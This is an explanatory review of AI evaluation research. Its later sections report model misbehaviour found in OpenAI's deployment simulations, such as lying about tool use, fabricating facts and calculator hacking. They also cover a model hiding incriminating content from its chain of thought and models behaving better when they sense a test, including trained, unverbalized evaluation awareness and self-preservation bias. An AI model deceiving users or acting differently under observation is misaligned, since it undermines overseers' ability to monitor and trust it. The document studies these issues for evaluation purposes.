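2. For each prompt, get one answer from the host and 100 from your own copy of the model.
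3. Score how unexpected each answer is. For every token, find its place in your copy's list of candidates, from most to least probable, and average the logarithms of these places.
4. Find where the host's answer ranks among your 100. If it scores higher than 30 of them, its rank is 0.30.
5. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if both models are the same. If most are above 0.8, for example, the host's answers are consistently too unexpected.

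Because the prompts look like ordinary traffic and each goes to the host only once, a dishonest host would have trouble recognising the test. Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a compressed copy. Averaged over these proportions, their test detected a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B 39% of the time, compared with 21% for model equality testing. For a 4-bit Llama model, the rates were 64% and 63% respectively. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies, which stay closer to the original.

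They also tested real hosts. The table gives the share of 500 trials in which each method reported a difference from the reference copy.

| Model and where it ran | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, own copy on another chip | 9% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Nebius | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Novita | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, own copy on another chip | 6% | 14% |
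| Mistral-7B, Hugging Face | 19% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B, own copy on another chip | 6% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Nebius | 31% | 43% |

The Llama model clearly behaved differently from the reference copy on both hosts. The 100% for Mistral was close to a false alarm, because Hugging Face's service left out a space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the figure fell to 21%.

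Comparing a host's outputs with those of a reference copy doesn't prove whether the host has substituted another model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several hosts and always took the most probable token. No host's output exactly matched that of their own copy, which they attribute to hardware and software differences. Tests can also miss a partial substitution. When a simulated host sent only 20% of requests to a compressed model, model equality testing flagged the host about as often as it would have by chance.

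Some substitutions that are hard to detect also do little damage. An 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, against 78.2% for the original. The much smaller Llama-3-8B lost more accuracy, falling from 20.4% to 15.2% on the MATH problems. Customers who care mainly about quality may learn more by running their own test questions on each host. Epoch AI found truncated answers and a lost effort setting by running benchmarks this way.

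Hardware attestation would give more direct evidence. The host runs the model inside a sealed part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment. The chip computes and signs a digital fingerprint of the software and weights, and the customer compares it with a published fingerprint. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer but no longer the host's description of the model.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an NVIDIA H100 chip running Llama-3-8B. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. That seems acceptable for a busy service. But hosts need suitable hardware and must agree to take part, and outsiders must be able to inspect the serving software. Customers can't force a provider to do any of this.

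### Do GardenBench's daily scores show drift?

An advantage of repeating a benchmark is that its results relate to tasks people recognise. For *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) built about 105 short tests in 11 groups, including naming birds, decoding ciphers and reading transit maps. In their published results for 17 to 31 August 2026, scores went up and down and leading models swapped places, which they took as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release.

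Their data don't support that conclusion, because they report no repeated runs on the same day to show how much an unchanged model's score varies. For a rough estimate, suppose a model always passes or always fails 80% of the 105 tests and has an even chance of passing each of the others. Its daily score would then have a standard deviation of 2.2 points even if the model never changed. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. If both scores varied this much, GPT-5.5 would score higher on more than a third of days.

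The largest swings came from two DeepSeek models, which is also what we would expect if the swings were due to chance. These models can't read images, so they took only 35 tests in four groups, and their overall score is the average of the four group scores. The smallest group has five tests, so one different answer there moves a DeepSeek model's overall score by 5 points. The same change moves the score by 1.8 points for a model that takes all 11 groups.

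One episode looks more promising, but a single high score followed by a lower one is weak evidence of a change. In a trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at almost 75% on 26 July and dropped the next day, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. The drop came two days before the announcement, and the model had also scored below GPT-5.5 a few days before its peak.

GardenBench could detect real drift by instead comparing one 14-day average with the next. If the daily standard deviation is 2.2 points, this comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.3 points. The full benchmark costs about $50 a run, so the missing null test, five runs on one day, would cost about $250. But the budget is already a constraint, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran several of the most expensive models less than once a day.

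### When a new release keeps the family name

Developers also announce new releases under a familiar family name, and buyers may assume that an older release's scores still apply. In *The Moving Target* (July 2026), Fan, Li and colleagues tested this assumption on four families of open models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave three successive releases from each family the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, social bias and safety, using three prompts.

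Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points, up or down, from one release to the next. In a simulation without drift, the average was 2.2 points. Of the changes, 47.5% were decreases. Qwen's score on the truthfulness test rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then dropped to 24.7%.

That last drop may partly reflect the test procedure. One of the three prompts asked the model to elaborate before answering, but Fan and colleagues cut every reply off at 64 tokens and counted the last letter in it as the answer. A wordier model might not have reached its answer within that limit. The researchers also used non-standard versions of four of the five tests, compressed every model to 4 bits and tested no model with more than 12 billion parameters. They didn't keep the results for individual questions, so nobody can run a paired comparison on their data.

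Some of the releases also differed in size. The last two Yi models, both version 1.5 and released in the same month, have 6 billion and 9 billion parameters. But size doesn't explain the overall result, because the average change between releases of the same size was still 7.7 points. These figures cover announced releases of small open models, so they don't show how often providers change a model silently. They do give buyers good reason to ask which release a published safety score came from, and to repeat the test before relying on that score for a newer release.

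## How much does performance depend on the person using the model?

Repeating a test on the right release still doesn't show how the user affects performance. In most of the experiments discussed so far, a script sent the model a complete question. People have to decide what to ask, which details to mention and whether to believe the answer, and a large medical study shows how much can go wrong in these steps.

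### Medical advice for 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being a patient. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each included irrelevant details about the patient's life, because real patients also have to work out which facts matter. Participants then chose the health service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

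Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right service for each. Four others, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants got credit if they named at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o was used by 340 people, Meta's Llama 3 by 343, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers, by 314. The other 301, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to each model 600 times.

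| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant with the model chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

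The control group was better at naming conditions than the people with a model. Its odds of success were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose a service. Overall, 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The gap of about 60 points in naming conditions probably overstates what users lose. A model that lists several conditions gets several chances at a match, whereas participants named only 1.33 on average. Choosing a service allows only one answer, so it is a fairer comparison. On that task, the models alone averaged 56.3%, at least 12 points more than people using them. The models alone also received a full description of the case written by doctors, an advantage no real assistant has.

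### Where the right answers got lost

The share of cases in which a relevant condition was named was 29 percentage points lower in participants' conversations with GPT-4o than when the model worked alone, and at least another 31 points lower in the participants' answers. Information was therefore lost both from participants to the model and from the model to participants.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

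The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. In the most worrying example, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages, but their transcript notes add that only the second person said the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked about it, and the first person's symptoms called for urgent care even without it.

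Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Neither exam scores nor user satisfaction predicted this well. Models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, while fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had done no better. In a very small study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave several chatbots similarly favourable ratings for their medical answers, while five physicians saw clear differences in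 quality.

Users with medical training can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. The British study used different cases and a different task, so training may not explain the whole difference between the two studies. But a medical student is more likely to know which symptoms to report and which suggestions to reject.

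Bean and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, and their participants were acting, without real pain or fear. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models and members of the public. Newer models would probably score higher when tested alone, but that would help with only the smaller part of the problem unless the models also asked users better questions and stated their main conclusion more clearly.

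### Benchmark questions in people's own words

Medicine is an unusually hard case because patients may not know what is relevant. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) instead used 396 self-contained questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from the knowledge test MMLU. Online workers could discuss each question with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and they earned a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer.

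The researchers also tested the models alone. A model's average score on each subject differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points when the model could reply only with a letter, and by 10 points when it could answer freely. Part of what looks like a user effect can therefore come from an unnatural test prompt.

The choice of model also mattered less once people were involved. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models answered freely on their own, but by only 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 when people first tried the question themselves. A company choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one based on tests of the models alone could easily overestimate what the expensive one would add.

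Only 34% of conversations followed the course a benchmark assumes, in which the user enters the question almost word for word, the model answers and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which a user with GPT-4o got a question wrong, even though GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts. In these conversations, the model gave the right answer 36% of the time, a wrong one 21% and no clear answer 43%. Users had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number the model needed.

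People sometimes improved on the models. With Llama, users scored higher than the model alone on 44% of questions and lower on 39%. Unlike the medical participants, these users clearly benefited from the chatbot. When people tried a question first, help from a model corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made 10% of their right answers wrong. A likely reason for the difference is that these users had the whole question on the screen and could copy it, while a patient has to decide what to ask.

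### One task spread over several messages

A user may get a worse answer by giving a model information in pieces instead of all at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 ordinary test instructions into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Before the user mentions the melting, a model may conclude that he needs three hours. Once the user mentions it, the model should start again. Since 8 snowballs melt each hour, the boy gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

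Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split into fragments over several messages than when the model got it all at once. This is a relative drop, so a score of 90% would fall to about 55%. Putting the same fragments into a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause.

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to separate lost ability from lost reliability. With *P90* as the score that only the best tenth of runs exceed, and *P10* as the score that only the worst tenth fall below, they define:

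aptitude = P90

unreliability = P90 − P10

Spreading the instruction over several messages lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability. The models could usually still do the task, but they often made assumptions about missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily. Setting the temperature to zero hardly helped. Repeating all the user's information in a final message raised GPT-4o's average from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it received the full instruction at once.

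It is unclear whether real users see a larger or smaller drop. It could be larger because real people sometimes change their minds or leave out details, which the simulated user never did. It could be smaller because few people reveal a request one fact at a time. But in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

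Newer models have narrowed the drop. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the test in September 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. The test limited every reply to 1,000 tokens, which might have held back models that reason at length. Laban's team also retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

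Targeted training may improve how models handle requests spread over several messages more than general progress has. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer such requests as they would if everything came in one message. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This fits the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that models have the ability but misunderstand what the user wants.

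Other tests compare the first turn of a conversation with later ones, but their results are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' real question threads, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. However, the second question is a different one and may be harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents with tools, Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The judge in that test could not see the results of earlier tool use, so it may have marked down answers that correctly relied on them.

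### Language, background, memory and settings

Users also change the prompt in ways they may not notice, through their language, their dialect or a remark such as "I'm a nurse". Many chat products save facts from earlier conversations and let people write standing preferences, such as a request for short answers. The software adds this material to the prompt, so two people who type identical questions can send the model different text. An evaluator who uses a new account or the API will miss these differences.

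Li and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of stored text when they studied what a model carries forward within one conversation. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The average final score rose by 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calls to software functions and fell by 13 on programming tasks, where earlier drafts were presumably useful. Saved memories from other conversations might also help with some tasks and harm others, but Li and colleagues did not test them.

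Neither large user study measured the effect of language, dialect or personal settings. Bean and colleagues required participants to speak English, and in both studies people used the models through research software instead of their own accounts. The results therefore can't show how well an assistant would serve someone who writes in Welsh or has two years of saved conversations. A company can test this on its own product by sending the same questions in matched versions that differ only in language, the user's stated job or saved memory. Since the versions are matched, the paired standard error applies. Fluent speakers should check the translations, because a bad one could be mistaken for a weakness in the model.

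### One average for several groups

Suppose 80% of the shop's customers write in English and 20% in Spanish. The assistant's average score depends on its score *s* for each group *g* and on that group's share *w* of the conversations:

average = Σ_g w_g × s_g

| | Score in English | Score in Spanish | Share in Spanish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 85% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| After an update, same customers | 87.5% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
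| No update, more Spanish-speaking customers | 85% | 60% | 40% | 75% |

In the second row, the assistant gets 10 points worse for Spanish speakers, but a small gain in English keeps the average at 80%. In the third row, the average falls by 5 points although the assistant treats every customer as before. A manager who looked only at the averages would miss the harmful update and might blame the model for a drop caused by the change in customers.

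The shop can separate the two by weighting each group's new score by its old share. For the third row, this gives 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80%, so the whole fall comes from the change in customers. For the second row, the result is also 80%, so the shop needs to look at each group's score as well.

Changes are harder to detect in small groups. If the shop drew separate random samples of 500 conversations before and after the update, each would include about 100 in Spanish. The standard error of the difference in the Spanish score would be 7 points, so a real fall of 10 points could easily look like chance. Detecting that fall 80% of the time would take about 385 Spanish conversations in each period. To get that many, the shop would need to sample more than 1,900 conversations at random per period, or it could deliberately sample more of the Spanish ones and weight each language by its true share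 when calculating the average.

The shop also has to know which groups to look for. A user's language is easy to detect, but the medical results suggest that expertise may matter just as much, and the software usually doesn't record expertise.

### Can a simulated user replace a person?

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a second language model play the user, as in tau-bench's customer-service tests. Bean and colleagues tried this with their medical scenarios. Simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right service in 57.3%, far more often than real participants. The simulated patients also varied much less: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or none did. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often people did.

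Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a similar bias in customer service. They had 451 people carry out 165 tau-bench tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2, then repeated the tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators also tended to volunteer details early and complain less when the agent made a mistake.

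Tau-bench scores a conversation by checking whether the shop's or airline's database ends in the expected state. People rated 71% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. So the 14-point gap shows that simulators make the benchmark easier, but it doesn't measure how many more customers would be satisfied.

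Realistic simulators are hard to build with instructions alone. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Training on data from real users helps more. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on their ChatBench conversations and tested it on questions that were not in its training data. The table shows the correlation between each method's score on a question and the score of real people using the same model.

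| Method | People with GPT-4o | People with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than a test with no user. After training, it predicted them more accurately than that test, but only slightly so for Llama. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for mathematics tutoring. Giving each simulator a profile of a user's knowledge and writing style raised the correlation with human judgements from 0.61 to 0.77, at less than 3% of the cost of testing with people.

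If a simulator's results correlate well with those of real users, it can be used to compare many versions of an assistant cheaply, but not to tell customers how often the assistant will succeed. The simulator can rank the versions correctly and still overestimate every version's success rate. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Their participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, so a shop with different customers would have to recruit some of those customers as testers.

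## Do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

A company that already runs an assistant can draw test messages from its customers' past conversations, which are more realistic than messages from actors or simulated users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed such conversations with new OpenAI models to forecast how often each model would misbehave after release. They then compared the forecasts with production traffic, the real requests and answers of a system in use.

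Replaying conversations predicted changes in failure rates better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did. Across all types of failure, though, it did no better than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the previous one.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
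2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Have an LLM judge check every reply for each failure on the list. The share of replies with a failure is the forecast. Freeze the forecast and the judge's instructions.
5. After release, use the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

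Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. GPT-5 was the judge.

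They compared the forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One used Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI builds from real conversations in which earlier models gave bad answers. The other assumed nothing would change from the previous model.

### Would a failure become more or less common?

The comparison with difficult prompts pools three model changes and covers only harmful content, because the prompts don't test for deception. In 13 cases, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes in the failure rate included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

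The gap between 12 and 7 comes from five cases. Three of these concern extremist content, where the difficult prompts produced no failures from either the old or the new model. Williams and colleagues counted these ties as wrong predictions. This is partly fair, because a test that no model fails can't warn of a rise, but in the ten cases without a tie the score was only 9 to 7. If the two methods were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same one about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the same categories recur across models.

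### The forecasts did not beat "no change"

For their main hypothesis, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the later result. With *p* as the forecast rate and *K* as the number of failures among *N* real replies, the score is:

loss = −[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N

Better forecasts have a lower loss, and the loss is especially high when a forecast makes a common failure look very rare. For GPT-5.4, simulation had a lower loss than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, so the study does not support the hypothesis that simulation is more accurate overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% success rate on direction (12 out of 13) but not the loss comparison.

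Five categories show how the successes and failures offset each other. The figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

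In the first row, lying about tools became three times as common, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. Common failures like these contribute most to the average loss.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 would typically have been about 15 or 7. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale, mostly because some failures are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is just under 0.9 whether we use the forecasts or GPT-5.2's rates.

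Simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat a prediction of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that large changes matter most for a decision to release. However, "no change" is bound to be wrong for categories chosen because they changed, and a company doesn't know before release which ones those will be.

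Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts are the April ones, which were made blind but finished after the release. The March forecasts didn't beat "no change" either, and their lead over the difficult prompts could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

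In the final analysis, that lead has a p-value of 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results. They also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made their own method look better. They published all three stages, so readers can see how much the conclusions changed.

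### A forecast that was 21 times too low

Calculator hacking means that a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. Chance can't explain the difference, because 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the observed rate and only 3 or 4 at the forecast rate.

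A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change after the release. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the environment were perfect, this replay would give the same failure rate as real use. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

observed / forecast = (observed / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast)

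The first ratio measures the environment and the second measures the change in conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator case. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, and they say they have since fixed this.

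Later evidence shows some improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for models released that July, describes a replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations that came within a median factor of 1.2 of the real rates for harmful content. That replay tests only the environment, and OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. A company that keeps improving its method has to keep the old version running for a while to find out how good its forecasts were.

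In the same report, OpenAI also reduces the problem by comparing a simulation of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with one of GPT-5.5. Any bias that affects both equally cancels out. OpenAI forecast about the same amount of harmful content overall, but predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a 10% threshold for significance without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance.

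### Conversations and failures outside the sample

The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues left out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. A hospital that uses the model through the API can't assume that its failure rates will be similar to those forecast.

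Habits also changed over the period the sample covers. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues now think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations.

OpenAI also built the models, chose the categories and supplied the judge. If the judge misses the same failures before and after release, the forecast will match the observed rate but both will be wrong, so companies have to measure and correct the judge's errors separately. Some categories depend on the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. A later model that wrote less in its reasoning could therefore appear more honest without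 being so.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one. To test for such rare failures, companies still need difficult prompts and people who deliberately try to make the model fail.

Smaller companies reach this limit much sooner. If the shop replayed 500 conversations, it would expect 0.2 cases of a failure as common as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking. It could still learn about faults that affect several percent of replies, such as misquoting the returns policy.

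The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have discovered it before release. But calculator hacking was unusually common in that model, so this result is weak evidence that the search would find subtler misbehaviour.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

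Replaying a chat requires only text, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, and its next step depends on the results. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems to find out whether it would damage them, and it usually can't reconstruct those systems exactly as they were.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI staff. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated session side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, about the same as guessing.

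Sessions that look real to one judge may still produce the wrong failure rate. It is better evidence that replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 produced rates close to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the study gives forecasts but no observed rates to check them against. It also used only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code, and employees of an AI company are not typical customers.

OpenAI has nevertheless begun to rely on these simulations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal Codex tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop may have occurred because misbehaviour was harder to detect.

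### Can a model tell a test from real use?

A model may also be less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests. A model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues measured signs of this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished conversation was a test or real use. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test for behaviour such as deception or sabotage. They also searched for metagaming, any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

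| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Conventional tests are easy to spot. The copy usually cited their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

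The first row measures whether a model can identify a test when someone asks. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, this doesn't show whether the model recognised the test while it was answering. The second row comes closer to measuring that, but its highest figure depends almost entirely on one test, in which the model could sabotage safety research. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 44% of the runs of that test, but never mentioned it in 8 of the 15 tests in the same group.

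The main weakness of OpenAI's difficult prompts as forecasts is that OpenAI selected them because earlier models had failed on them. Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain why simulation gave better forecasts, because the difficult prompts also come from real conversations and so lack most of the cues that make an artificial test obvious.

### Does recognising a test change the behaviour?

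Telling a model that it is being tested often has a clear effect on its behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. When it added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, the bias fell greatly in almost all the models that got the sentence. Without that sentence, most models showed little or no sign of suspecting a test.

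*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) altered the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in an open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Strengthening that activity lowered the model's self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing it hardly changed the score, probably because the model rarely suspected a test in the first place. Words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of its normal answers. So even if a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, its ordinary test score may not be distorted.

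Several studies find that models' behaviour changes little when they say, unprompted, that they are being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), compared open reasoning models' answers with and without such statements and also inserted the statements into the models' reasoning. They found only a limited effect. Sheshadri and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models. In *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace*, an apparent effect of 22 percentage points in one model disappeared when the experiment was repeated on a new sample.

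When a model thinks it is being tested, it may comply more or less often depending on what it thinks the test is for. An average over all such cases could show no effect even if both changes are large. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, distinguished two kinds of statement in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Inserting such statements into the reasoning moved compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases.

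The effect can also persist when the model writes nothing about a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of annotation to their code more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from the reasoning. A gap of 7 points remained in one model and 65 points in another. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that silent awareness is possible but not how common it is. The very low rates in the second row of the table therefore can't rule out awareness in replayed conversations.

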